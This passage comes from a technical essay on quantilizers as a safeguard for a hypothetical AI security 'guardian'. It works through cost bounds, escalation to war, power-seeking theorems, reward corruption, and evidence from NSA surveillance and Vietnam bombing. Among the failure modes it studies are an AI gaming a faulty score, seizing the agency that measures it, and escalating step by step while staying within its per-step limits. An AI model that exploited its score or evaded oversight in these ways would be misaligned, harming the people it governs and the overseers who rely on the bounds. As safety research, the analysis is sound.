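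If the training record contains no wars, the model fits it better by assigning war a lower probability than the true one. This underestimate makes the quantilizer safer, because the ratio cap limits the quantilizer's probability of war to a fixed multiple of the model's.

Overstating the probability of war is the more dangerous error because it loosens the quantilizer's limit on war by the same factor. A model that makes war ten times as likely loses about 0.00067 points per decision, which is more than for the opposite error but still very little. A language model that has learned about governments from books and news could easily make this error, since historians write far more about wars than about inspections.

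Designers can ask a model for as many decisions as they like, which they can't do with real officials. If the model starts a war in one decision in 10,000, a million simulated decisions would contain about 100 wars and give the rate to within about 10%. The designers would have to simulate the situations the guardian will face, including crises. They could then put a fairly reliable limit on how often the quantilizer starts wars, but they still wouldn't know how many people an average war kills.

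### The dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman considered a society that can't rule out a catastrophe and has only limited data on how likely each level of damage is. His *dismal theorem* is that, under certain assumptions about how badly people would suffer, the expected loss is infinite and the society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

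Suppose the logarithm of a war's death toll follows a bell curve, so that war sizes are log-normal and their average is finite. The designers don't know the curve's width and have to estimate it from past wars. A forecast that allows for every possible width follows Student's t distribution on the logarithmic scale, which has power-law tails. Converting logarithms back into deaths makes the tail so heavy that the average is infinite, however many wars are in the record. The officials' true expected cost would be finite, but the designers' best estimates of that cost and of the cost bound would be infinite.

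William Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only in special conditions, one of which is that welfare falls without limit as people become poorer. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if the loss from a catastrophe has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending on prevention as a heavy-tailed one.

The log-normal distribution of war sizes from earlier, with a median of about 26,000 deaths, shows how much the theorem matters here. If the distribution's width is known exactly, an event drawn from it has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of reaching 8 billion deaths. The chance rises to about 1 in 14,000 if the width is estimated from 51 events, and to about 1 in 106 if it is estimated from only five.

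The last figure is absurd as a forecast, because it implies that one purge in a hundred kills everyone on Earth. The method behind it uses only five data points and ignores everything else people know about purges. The critics are right that including such knowledge, such as a maximum death toll, removes the infinity. Weitzman accepted that a limit on the loss makes the result finite, but argued persuasively that the result then depends heavily on a limit nobody knows how to set. The averages from Clauset's fit also depend heavily on such a limit.

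An infinite estimate of the average harm can't guide the choice of q, because it makes the bound infinite for every q. If the harm has a finite maximum, the best q is less sensitive to the average than the bound is. In the earlier example with proxy scores from 0 to 100, the guaranteed value was 100 − 50q − k/q, where k is the average hidden loss in the officials' decisions. The best q is the square root of k/50, so a ninefold error in k changes it only about threefold.

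The two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. Suppose designers can't tell whether k is 0.5 or nine times that, 4.5. The best q is 0.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second:

| Choice of q | Guaranteed value if k = 0.5 | Guaranteed value if k = 4.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 83.3 | 70 |

Designers give up about 7 points if they wrongly assume the larger loss and 20 if they wrongly assume the smaller one. So it's better to optimize less when the average harm could be several times higher than the recorded average.

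## Whether the measures that score best are also the most harmful

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer that copies the invented officials has an expected cost of 1 unit if its score ranks routine measures first, about 1,101 if the score is unrelated to harm, and 109,900 if harsher measures always score higher. The expected harm within the cost bound therefore depends on how a real security score would rank surveillance, purges and wars. In theory these should rank near the top, but there is evidence that they often fail to stop threats.

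### Why harsh measures might score best

A guardian's score is the number of threats it stops. A measure that covers more people usually catches everyone a narrower one would have caught, and a few others. Permanent measures also stop more threats than temporary ones, since a scientist can try again after a licence suspension but not after being killed. Most of the people harmed by the extra coverage are innocent, and the score doesn't count their losses.

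Suppose one of 1,000 laboratories is preparing an attack. Officials rank the laboratories by suspicion and close some of them, starting from the top:

| Laboratories closed | Chance of stopping the attack | Extra closures per percentage point gained |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | – |
| 10 | 80% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 180 |

Most officials would refuse the last step, which closes 900 more laboratories to gain 5 percentage points. But a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so closing every laboratory ranks first whether it adds 5 percentage points or a millionth of one.

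The weak premise is that wider measures stop more threats. It holds if people don't react to them, but people who lose relatives or businesses may join the other side. Some of the harm then affects the score by creating new threats.

This correction works only if the victims can retaliate in a way the score measures and within the period it covers. Angry survivors of a clumsy purge may retaliate in time to affect the next year's figures, but a thorough purge leaves few people able to do so. Retaliation may therefore lower the scores of half-measures more than those of the most extreme measures.

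### Power and the number of options

Another argument applies whatever the guardian's goal is. Harsh measures often give more power to whoever orders them, and power is useful for most goals. The theorem about quantilizers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* supports this argument, but only for a uniform base distribution over a finite list of options. The swaps that match options giving up power with options keeping it must also leave the whole list unchanged. Even then, the theorem only counts ways of shuffling the scores among the outcomes, and it doesn't predict what will happen under any one score.

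For example, suppose a guardian with emergency powers can hand them back, keep them to watch people, or keep them to detain people. Three different scores can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. With equal base probabilities and q = 1/3, the quantilizer takes the best-scoring outcome, so it keeps the powers in four of the six assignments. An agent that always chose the *worst*-scoring outcome would also keep them in four of the six, and the paper also proves a general version of this. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes that involve keeping power, and it requires no skill at pursuing goals.

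Real officials don't choose uniformly. Suppose they hand the powers back 98% of the time and keep them for each of the other purposes 1% of the time. The theorem no longer applies, but the quantilizer's chance of handing the powers back is easy to calculate:

| Rank of handing powers back | Equal probabilities, q = 1/3 | Officials, q = 0.1 | Officials, q = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First (2 of 6 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
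| Second (2 of 6) | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Third (2 of 6) | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The officials' restraint carries over to the quantilizer at q = 0.1 but not at q = 0.01, where the results are the same as with equal probabilities.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of the theorem, which concerned maximizers. One objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so shuffled versions of those goals reveal little about its behaviour. Another is that the count depends on how the outcomes are divided. If shutdown is a single state, most shuffled goals favour avoiding it. But if designers replace that state with a large network of harmless ones, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave, the same theorem implies that most shuffled goals favour entering the network.

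The second objection also applies to security measures. There are far more ways to word a telephone call than to start a war, so if each wording is a separate option with the same base probability as each way of starting a war, most shuffles favour telephoning.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the general argument. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would include a worldwide guardian like Goertzel's.

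A guardian's designers know what its score rewards, so they can ask directly whether controlling more people would stop more threats, without reasoning about shuffled scores. It often would, for the reasons given in the laboratory example, and the theorem adds little to those reasons.

### Surveillance with little to show for it

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records in bulk. It eventually collected nearly all the call records of certain American companies, including numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. Analysts could start from one suspicious number and look up its contacts, then their contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts, one suspicious number would lead to about a million telephones.

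The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency, reviewed the program with access to classified material. Its chairman told Congress that the program had shown only minimal value (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The board found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not involved in planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without them.

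That is a very poor result for such wide coverage, but a review of past cases can't count plots that people abandoned because they feared surveillance. The board also split three to two on key findings about the program's value, as two later members note in *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*.

Congress later replaced the program with one that did not collect records in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reports that the replacement still collected 434 million call records in 2018, including duplicates, and covered more than 19 million telephone numbers. Officials who avoid bulk collection can therefore still end up with very wide surveillance.

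### Bombing that strengthened the enemy

The evidence on bombing in the Vietnam War is stronger, because it comes close to an experiment. American planners had a computer combine the answers to 169 questions into a security rating for each hamlet, from 1 to 5. The computer rounded each rating to a whole number before printing it. Two hamlets rated 2.49 and 2.51 would be almost equally secure, but planners would see a 2 and a 3 and were more likely to bomb the hamlet with the lower number.

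Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used these cutoffs to separate the effects of bombing from the reasons for it. They estimate what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount:

| Outcome | Change in probability, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| The village has a communist guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The communists' political branch is active | +25 |
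| The communists attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| People have access to a primary school | −16 |
| People take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

On average, 38% of villages had a guerrilla squad, so an increase of 27 points is very large. The cutoffs had no effect during a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the ratings but planners did not receive them. This makes it more likely that the later differences came from the bombing.

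Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the US Army's region and the Marines' region. The Army relied on overwhelming firepower, while the Marines put soldiers in villages and supported development. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer attacks, and people there had better opinions of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. This evidence is weaker, since the Army and the Marines may have differed in other ways.

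Force doesn't backfire everywhere. Dell and Querubin cite Lyall's study of Chechnya, in which insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled. Lyall argues that the choice of villages was close to random, partly because the soldiers firing were often drunk. Dell and Querubin also cite research in which civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgency forces led to more insurgent violence in Afghanistan but not in Iraq.

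The Vietnam results also cover only more conventional bombing, not the most extreme measures. Dell and Querubin explicitly leave open what would have happened if the United States had used nuclear weapons. Most of the invented officials' expected cost comes from war, and evidence about ordinary airstrikes is a poor guide to how a score would rank war.

### True, predicted and measured effects

A quantilizer may rank harsh measures highly even if they usually fail. It has to rank measures before anyone takes them, so its score is normally a prediction. Many planners in Vietnam predicted that bombing would work. General William DePuy's solution was "more bombs, more shells, more napalm". A system trained on such judgements would put bombing near the top, even though the bombing would do all its harm without stopping the threat.

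Training the system on results instead of opinions helps only if the results cover a long enough period and measure the right thing. Intelligence officials listed twelve cases in which they said the NSA's telephone records had contributed to a success. A score based on that list would rate the program well, although the board found that the records had made no concrete difference in any of the cases.

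The next table gives invented figures for how many threats each of the officials' five measures stops. A negative number means the measure creates more threats than it stops.

| Measure | Predicted effect | Measured after a month | True effect over ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine measures | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coercive measures | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Mass surveillance | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Purge | 50 | 40 | −10 |
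| War | 70 | 60 | −20 |
| **Quantilizer's expected cost, q = 0.01** | **109,900** | **109,009** | **1** |

If the score is the true effect, the quantilizer always chooses routine measures. If the score is the predicted effect, it chooses only surveillance, purges and wars. The one-month figures correctly show that surveillance achieves nothing, so coercive measures take its place. But the expected cost falls by less than 1%, because purges and wars keep their high scores. Similarly, a designer who fully accepted the board's findings on telephone records would have removed very little of the danger.

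An accurate long-run score would be best, but it is hard to get in time. Dell and Querubin published their results more than 40 years after the last American troops left Vietnam.

Even a score that is right about harsh measures on average can rank many of them near the top. Suppose the scores of all measures other than war follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while wars have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The best-scoring 1% of measures are those above about 9.7, and wars' scores vary so much that 31% of them exceed that cutoff.

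A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then go to war in roughly 0.3% of its decisions, about 31 times as often as the officials. If the score is otherwise unrelated to harm, the quantilizer's expected cost is about 31,600 units, or 29% of the bound. The spread could reflect real differences between wars or errors in prediction, and heavy-tailed errors would make extreme scores more common. Wars stay out of the top fraction only if nearly every war the officials might start has a low score.

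### How sure a designer would have to be

A designer who has read the evidence from Vietnam might conclude that harsh measures probably score badly and that a small q is therefore safe. But "probably" isn't enough. Suppose there is some chance that the score ranks the costliest measures first, and that otherwise it ranks routine measures first. The quantilizer's expected cost, averaged over the two possibilities, is:

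| Chance that the costliest measures rank first | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 111 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 551 | 5,496 |
| 20% | 2,201 | 21,981 |
| 100% | 10,999 | 109,900 |

The officials cause 1,100.8 units of expected harm. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes less than that only if the designer is at least 99% sure that the most harmful measures don't rank first. With q = 0.1, being 90% sure is enough.

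The same rule holds whenever a few rare measures do almost all the harm. In the bad case, the quantilizer's expected cost is close to 1/q times the officials', so the chance of the bad case must be below q for the quantilizer to have the lower expected cost overall. Stronger optimization means a smaller q, so it requires stronger evidence that the most harmful measures don't also score best. If the designer gives the bad case a 5% chance, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the quantilizer's expected cost from half the officials' to five times the officials'.

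The evidence on harsh measures doesn't come close to justifying 99% confidence. Members of a board with access to classified files disagreed about the value of a single surveillance program, and studies of bombing and shelling reached opposite conclusions in different countries. If a guardian's score really measured long-run results, 90% might be defensible, though hardly for kinds of war that nobody has fought.

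A designer who chooses q = 0.01 because they think harsh measures usually backfire is relying on a claim about the effects of war rather than on the cost bound. The bound holds however the score ranks harsh measures.

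## Repeated decisions and escalation

A guardian would make many decisions, so even a small chance of disaster in each one adds up. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer that copies the invented officials can go to war in up to 1% of its decisions. Over 100 decisions, its chance of starting at least one war can reach 63% (1 − 0.99^100), compared with about 1% for the officials. At one decision a day, its first war could come after only 100 days on average, while the officials' would come after about 27 years. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's chance of war is at most 9.5% over 100 decisions, but it can reach 63% over 1,000.

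If the harms of separate decisions add up, repetition doesn't change the ratio in the guarantee. The officials' expected cost over 100 decisions is 110,080 units and the quantilizer's is at most 11,008,000, which is still 100 times as much. The ratio can become much higher when the harm comes from a combination of decisions, as when a crisis escalates into a war.

### Quantilizing each decision or the whole plan

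Taylor's 2015 post shows the difference with two unrelated games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The trusted source picks its numbers at random, and q is 1/8.

A system that quantilizes each game separately always names a number above 0.875 in both. One that quantilizes the whole plan picks at random from the best eighth of all pairs of numbers, which are those with a sum of at least 1.5.

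Suppose all the harm comes from naming a number above 0.875 in both games. The source does this 1/64 of the time. The first system, which quantilizes each game separately, does it every time, so its expected cost is 64 times the source's. The second, which quantilizes both games together, does it an eighth of the time, so its expected cost is 8 times the source's, the most the cost bound allows. The first system earns more, averaging 1.875 compared with about 1.67 for the second and 1 for the source. Over n decisions, quantilizing each one separately can multiply the expected cost by (1/q)^n.

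Taylor also found a condition that prevents this. If the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision, the cost bound applies to every term, so the sum is at most 1/q times the source's total cost. By this measure, quantilizing each decision separately is then as safe as quantilizing the whole plan.

But costs in security work often don't add up this way. Suppose officials decide separately whether to detain each of five opposition leaders, and detain each one 10% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could detain all five every time. It would then detain ten times as many people as the officials do on average, which the bound allows. But if the main harm is the end of competitive elections, which happens only when all five are detained, the officials would cause it once in 100,000 cases and the quantilizer would cause it every time.

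Taylor illustrates the danger with a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each an equal chance. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could choose its trades to spell out the source code of a hostile superintelligence. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so anyone who assumed additive costs would conclude that the AI was at most twice as costly as random trading. But random trading has only a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of producing any particular file of that length.

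Taylor notes that separate quantilizing would not produce such a program, and suspects that this approach is usually not dangerous. The post leaves open whether some weaker assumption could allow separate quantilizing while ruling out the hostile program. The five detentions are a harder case than the trades, because each detention might score well on its own and no coordination is necessary.

### An escalation ladder

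Clauset and colleagues found that wars mostly become large by escalating. Leaders usually have several chances to stop. A crisis might have ten steps, from a formal protest to full-scale war. If officials continue at each step with probability 0.1 and otherwise back down, they reach war once in ten billion crises.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses one step at a time may continue whenever continuing scores better. It then continues every time and always reaches war, even though it obeys the ratio cap at every step.

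| q | Highest chance of continuing at each step | Highest chance of war, step by step | Highest chance of war, whole plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1 in 9.8 million | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.2 | 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.1 | 100% | certain | 1 in 1 billion |

Even q = 0.5, which is very mild optimization, makes war up to 1,024 times as likely if the system chooses each of ten steps separately. This can happen whenever one more step of pressure scores higher than backing down at all ten steps, even if war itself doesn't score highly.

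The cost bound still holds at each step, but a step's expected cost depends on who makes the later decisions. Suppose a war costs 10 million units. If officials take over after the first step, that step leads to war once in a billion cases, so its expected cost is 0.01 units. If the quantilizer stays in charge, the same step leads to war every time and costs 10 million units. A designer who estimates the cost of each step from what happened when officials took it will use 0.01 units, when the correct figure with the quantilizer in charge is 10 million.

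Real officials may also find it harder to back down as a crisis goes on. If they continue 10% of the time at each of the first five steps and 90% of the time at each of the last five, they reach war in about one in 169,000 crises. A step-by-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 can still reach it every time. The increase is smaller here only because the officials are more likely to reach war themselves.

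### Quantilizing the whole plan

The alternative is to treat an entire plan as one action. Carey does this for the car, robot and pinball tasks, where an "action" has to be a complete policy, a rule for what to do in every possible situation. The original proof then applies without any assumption about how costs combine, and the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the officials to reach war.

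The ladder shows how strict this is. Suppose plans that go further up the ladder always score better. The best tenth of the officials' plans are those that take at least the first step, so a whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.1 always takes that step, then continues 10% of the time at each later step, as the officials do. With q = 0.01, it always takes the first two steps and then behaves like the officials.

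This restraint also applies to good decisions. In the earlier example, officials' plans had proxy scores from 0 to 100, all equally common, with an average of 50. The table extends that example to plans made up of many unrelated decisions, each scored in the same way. It gives the average score per decision for a whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.01.

| Decisions in the plan | Average score per decision |
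|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.5 |
| 10 | about 74 |
| 100 | about 58 |
| 1,000 | about 52 |

A system that quantilized each decision separately would average 99.5 regardless of the number of decisions. The whole-plan system does worse because lucky and unlucky choices average out over a long plan, so even the best 1% of the officials' plans are only slightly better than their typical ones. To average 90 over 100 decisions, the system would need a q below 10^-50, which would make the cost bound useless.

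*When to use quantilization* lists several conditions for using the method, one of which is that doing better than a human by some small factor must be enough. A guardian that runs for years and is supposed to stop threats that officials can't stop probably doesn't meet this condition. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes the same problem outside quantilizers, in defences that keep a learning system close to a safe reference policy. These defences can block real improvements along with the exploitation of a faulty score.

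Shorter plans leave more room for improvement but weaken the guarantee. If designers divide a decade into ten one-year plans and quantilize each one separately, a harm that takes all ten years to develop can become (1/q)^10 times as likely.

The whole-plan guarantee also assumes that other governments respond to the guardian's actions as they would to the same actions by officials. If a rival attacks because it has learned that an AI is in charge, the harm doesn't come from the plan, so comparing the plan with human plans doesn't bound that harm.

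### Limiting the time spent in each state

In a LessWrong post dated April 2018, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes *quantilal control*, a compromise between quantilizing each step and quantilizing the whole plan. Her model assumes that the world is always in one of a finite number of states, such as peace, crisis or war, and that the agent's actions affect which state comes next. Each state has a known score and an unknown harm, which is never negative. Later periods can count less than earlier ones.

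Write Z(s) for the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later periods discounted, and Z₀(s) for the officials' share. Let h(s) be the harm per period in that state, and let r be the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states. Then, by the same argument as for the cost bound,

Σ Z(s) h(s) ≤ r × Σ Z₀(s) h(s)

The agent chooses the behaviour that maximizes its average score minus k × r, where k is the officials' average hidden harm. This is the earlier trade-off with r in place of 1/q. The agent can't just sample from the best fraction of states, because it may have to pass through other states to reach them. But Kosoy proves that a computer can find the best behaviour in polynomial time. If each period counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, the agent needs to know only the current state. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, it may have to choose at random.

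On the escalation ladder, this works much better than quantilizing step by step. Officials are almost never at war, and an agent with r = 10 can spend at most ten times as much of its time at war as they do, however it gets there. It can still improve many unrelated decisions at once, because improving one doesn't use up the allowance for the others.

Experimental evidence supports limiting states instead of actions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained systems on faulty scores for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and chatbot answers, penalizing departures from a base policy. In every environment, penalties based on the states a system reached gave better results on the true objective than penalties based on its actions. In some environments, it was hard to find an action penalty that prevented exploitation of the score and still allowed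 much improvement.

The recommended penalty, the χ² divergence, is weaker than a ratio cap where disasters are rare. It depends on the average squared change in frequency, so a large increase in one rare state may add little to it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² divergence of 99 from the officials and can go to war in at most 1% of its decisions, while other systems with the same divergence could go to war in about 10%.

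Quantilal control requires the total harm to be a sum of harms that each depend only on the current state. War fits this fairly well if the states are detailed enough, because deaths add up and the number in any month depends largely on how intense the war is that month. The five detentions fit only if the state includes how many leaders are already in prison. Designers could make any harm fit by including the whole history in the state, but then every history would be a separate state, and the limit would be as strict as the one from quantilizing the whole plan.

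Entrenched surveillance fits the assumption but reveals another weakness. Suppose officials introduce permanent mass surveillance with a probability of 1% a year, nobody ever repeals it, and each year counts 95% as much as the one before. Under the officials, the expected discounted share of time spent under surveillance is about 16%. If an agent introduces surveillance in the first year, the share is 95%, about six times as much. A limit of r = 10 therefore allows the agent to introduce it with certainty. If each year counts 99% as much as the one before, the agent's share is only about twice the officials'. The more weight designers give to the future, the weaker the protection against permanent harm, because the officials would probably have caused the harm eventually.

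Adding the date to each state would help for a while. The agent could then introduce surveillance in the first year with at most 10% probability. By the eleventh year, however, the officials would have introduced it with more than 10% probability, so the limit would no longer restrict the agent.

### Choosing at random among good states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses a quantilizing agent that doesn't copy people. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but a few states are *corrupt*, meaning the agent observes the wrong reward there. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

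If the corrupt states are a share f of the total, the best threshold is 1 − √f, and the agent's long-run average loss compared with a perfectly informed agent is at most

1 − (1 − √f)²

With 0.1% of states corrupt, this is about 0.06. The result also requires that good states are common and that the agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to stay in a state is rare outside toy problems.

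One experiment tested quantilizing agents on a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned almost no true reward. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because an agent that happens to settle on the corrupt tile stays there.

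When the agent has to keep moving, sampling from the best-scoring policies may not help. If one corrupt state has a very high observed reward and can be reached in many ways, the best-scoring policies may all lead to it. For example, a guardian might find thousands of ways to take control of the agency that counts attacks. The 2017 paper's solution is to sample among policies that earn their rewards in different states, although the guarantee is often weak. A quantilizer based on human plans is protected differently, because it can take over the agency at most 1/q times as often as officials do.

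War and entrenched surveillance fit these assumptions badly. An agent that must visit every state before choosing would have to try war and mass surveillance first. Because rewards are bounded, a small loss of reward can also represent a very large harm. If a reward of 0 represents the hypothetical war's 10 million units of harm and 1 represents no harm, a loss of 0.06 is 600,000 units per decision, more than five times the cost bound for q = 0.01.

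Permanent harms violate the assumption that the agent can always get back to where it started. The version for moving agents instead requires the weaker condition that the long-run results of any fixed policy don't depend on the starting state. A surveillance state that can suppress all opposition fails this condition too, because a policy that would preserve freedom in a free country may never restore it in one already under surveillance. A war that eventually ends can satisfy the weaker condition, but the guarantee covers only the average over unlimited time, and the harm from a ten-year war adds nothing to that average.

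## Ways to strengthen the guarantee and what each one gives up

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer that copies the invented officials has a cost bound of 110,080 units per decision. The simplest way to lower the bound is to raise q. If a government will accept an expected cost of at most 2,000 units, q must be at least 1,100.8/2,000, or about 0.55. Raising q can't lower the bound below 1,100.8 units, the expected cost of plain imitation, because q can't exceed 1.

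At q = 0.55, at least 82% of decisions must be routine, and war can happen at most once in about 5,500 decisions. But the system does little more than avoid the officials' worse ideas. In the example with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, it averages 72.5, compared with 50 for imitation and 99.5 for q = 0.01. A budget of 2,000 units rules out even best-of-2 sampling, whose ratio cap of 2 gives a bound of 2,201.6.

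### Choosing q

If the score and the cost are in the same units, designers can choose the q with the highest guaranteed value, which is the average score of the kept actions minus the cost bound. Let A be that average, u the score at the cutoff, and k the officials' expected cost. Discarding a small base probability d from the bottom of the kept fraction raises the average score by (A − u) × d/q and the cost bound by (k/q) × d/q. Lowering q therefore improves the guarantee as long as

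A − u > k/q

The best q is the one at which the average score of the kept actions exceeds the cutoff score by exactly the cost bound. In the example with scores from 0 to 100 and k = 0.5, this again gives q = 0.1.

For the invented officials, lowering q all the way to 0.01 makes sense only if the top 1% of measures score on average at least 110,080 units above the 1% cutoff. If the officials' average score is less than 1,100.8 units above their lowest score, imitating them gives the best guarantee. *When to use quantilization* reaches a similar conclusion in general terms. Imitation is best for many scores, and maximizing could give the best guarantee only if the average score rose faster than 1/q as q fell, which Carey calls pathological.

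In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen objects to setting q from a cost budget because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. He would instead set q from the measured accuracy of the score. Designers would compare the system's estimates with human judgements held out from training, then use a statistical inequality to turn the average error into an upper limit.

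Estimating the average error from a sample of decisions works poorly when disasters are rare. Suppose the designers check 1,000 decisions and know only that each error is between 0 and 10 million units. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound the true average, adds about 387,000 units to the observed average at 95% confidence, which is about 350 times the officials' true expected cost. Reducing the addition to 1,100 units would require checking about 124 million decisions.

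### Declining to act

A quantilizer could also refuse to act unless its guaranteed value is above zero, the value of doing nothing. Taylor's second derivation includes this option. Acting half the time would halve the guaranteed value, so the best policy is to always act when that value is positive and never act when it is negative. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer would act only if the top 1% of measures had an average score above 110,080 in cost units.

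Suppose an engineered pandemic would do 10 million units of harm. The guardian would act only if its top measures reduced the chance of the pandemic by more than 1.1 percentage points on average. It would never act against a threat of 100,000 units, even if its measures were certain to work, because preventing that threat is worth less than the harm the measures might do.

Lowering q doesn't avoid this problem. Multiplying both sides of the condition by q shows that the kept scores, each weighted by the officials' probability, must add up to more than 1,100.8. Lowering q removes terms from that sum, so if all the scores are positive, a weakly optimizing guardian will act on every threat that a strongly optimizing one would, and on some others.

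Refusing leaves the threat in place. If refusing also returns the decision to the officials, the quantilizer's expected cost should be compared with theirs, because they may go to war too. Its expected cost can exceed theirs by at most 99 × 1,100.8, or about 108,979 units, so it should act only if its average score exceeds theirs by more than that.

The rule also depends on the size of the scores, whereas an ordinary quantilizer uses only their order. If officials double every estimate of the threat, the scores will double, which might turn a refusal into a decision to act.

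### Filtering the base distribution

War and purges supply 1,090 of the officials' 1,100.8 units of expected cost. If designers delete both from the base distribution and rescale the rest, the expected cost falls to about 10.8 units. The difficulty is that a filter has to catch nearly every war:

| Filter | Base expected cost | Cost bound, q = 0.01 | Lowest q for a budget of 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
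| None | 1,100.8 | 110,080 | 0.55 |
| Removes every purge and war | 10.8 | 1,081 | 0.005 |
| Misses 1% of wars | 20.8 | 2,082 | 0.010 |
| Misses 10% of wars | 110.9 | 11,091 | 0.055 |

A filter that misses 1% of wars gives almost twice the bound of one that misses none. Filtering still gives up by far the least of the remedies in the example. With the 1% miss rate, the bound at q = 0.01 is about the same as the unfiltered officials' bound at q = 0.53.

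The filter also barely weakens the general guarantee. Purges and wars make up 0.1% of decisions, so removing them makes the others only slightly more common. The quantilizer now takes any action at most 100.1 times as often as the officials do, up from 100. The bound still covers harms that nobody thought to filter out.

To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of wars, designers would have to test it on about 300 wars with no misses. Clauset's data contain only 95 wars between states. A perfect result on all of them would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 3.1%, which gives a bound of about 4,190 units. If the filter was trained on history books, its training data probably also included those wars.

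Filtering gives up one of the quantilizer's main attractions, that its designers don't need to recognize harmful actions. It also leaves the guardian unable to fight when fighting is the right response. A hostile government that knew this could exploit it, so people would probably have to keep control of the decision whether to fight.

Once the filter removes purges and wars, surveillance accounts for 83% of the remaining cost. If surveillance leads to a later purge in 1 of 100 cases, as in the earlier example, the bound with a perfect filter rises from 1,081 to about 1,980 units. This happens because the filter removes only direct orders to purge people, not purges that follow from a permitted measure.

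### Skipping the top of the ranking

The highest-scoring actions are the most likely to exploit a flaw in the score, and an ordinary quantilizer can still sample them. Gillen finds that the best distribution sometimes excludes these actions. This happens because the designers in his version know how reliable their estimates are for different actions, and the estimates for the highest-scoring ones can be too noisy to be worth using.

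Suppose a system skips the top 1% of the ranking and samples from the next 9%. It may take each of those actions 1/0.09, or 11.1, times as often as the officials do, compared with 10 times for a quantilizer that uses the whole top 10%. The cost bound therefore rises from 11,008 to about 12,231 units. What happens to the actual expected cost depends on where the harm is:

| How the score ranks measures | Top 10% | Top 10% without the top 1% |
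|---|---:|---:|
| Harsher is always better | 10,999 | 10 |
| Wars best, then routine measures | 10,001 | 1 |
| Wars just below the top 1%, routine measures around them | 10,001 | 11,112 |

In the first two rows, skipping the top removes almost all the harm. In the third row, wars rank slightly lower, so skipping the top makes them more likely.

*AISC team report: Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), by a team at the research program AI Safety Camp, gives examples of both kinds. In some simulations, the errors in the score varied much more for some actions than for others. Actions with very high scores were then worth little more than average, and actions with modest scores were worth more. But when the errors came from several sources with different averages, true value also dipped in the middle of the ranking.

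The report also finds that a system with correct beliefs about the errors should pick the action with the highest expected true value. Randomizing and skipping the top-ranked actions are useful because those beliefs may be wrong. But a designer who skips exactly the top 1% also relies on a belief about where the errors are.

When the cost function is completely unknown, skipping the top-scoring actions lowers the average score without improving the cost bound. A quantilizer with q = 0.09 has the same ratio cap of 11.1 and keeps those actions. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, it averages 95.5, while the system that skips the top averages 94.5.

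### Limits that average over actions

Developers of language models usually limit the *KL divergence* instead of the largest ratio:

KL = Σ Q(a) × ln(Q(a)/P(a))

Its unit is the nat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each kept action 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. (It is slightly lower if the cutoff falls in the middle of an action's probability.)

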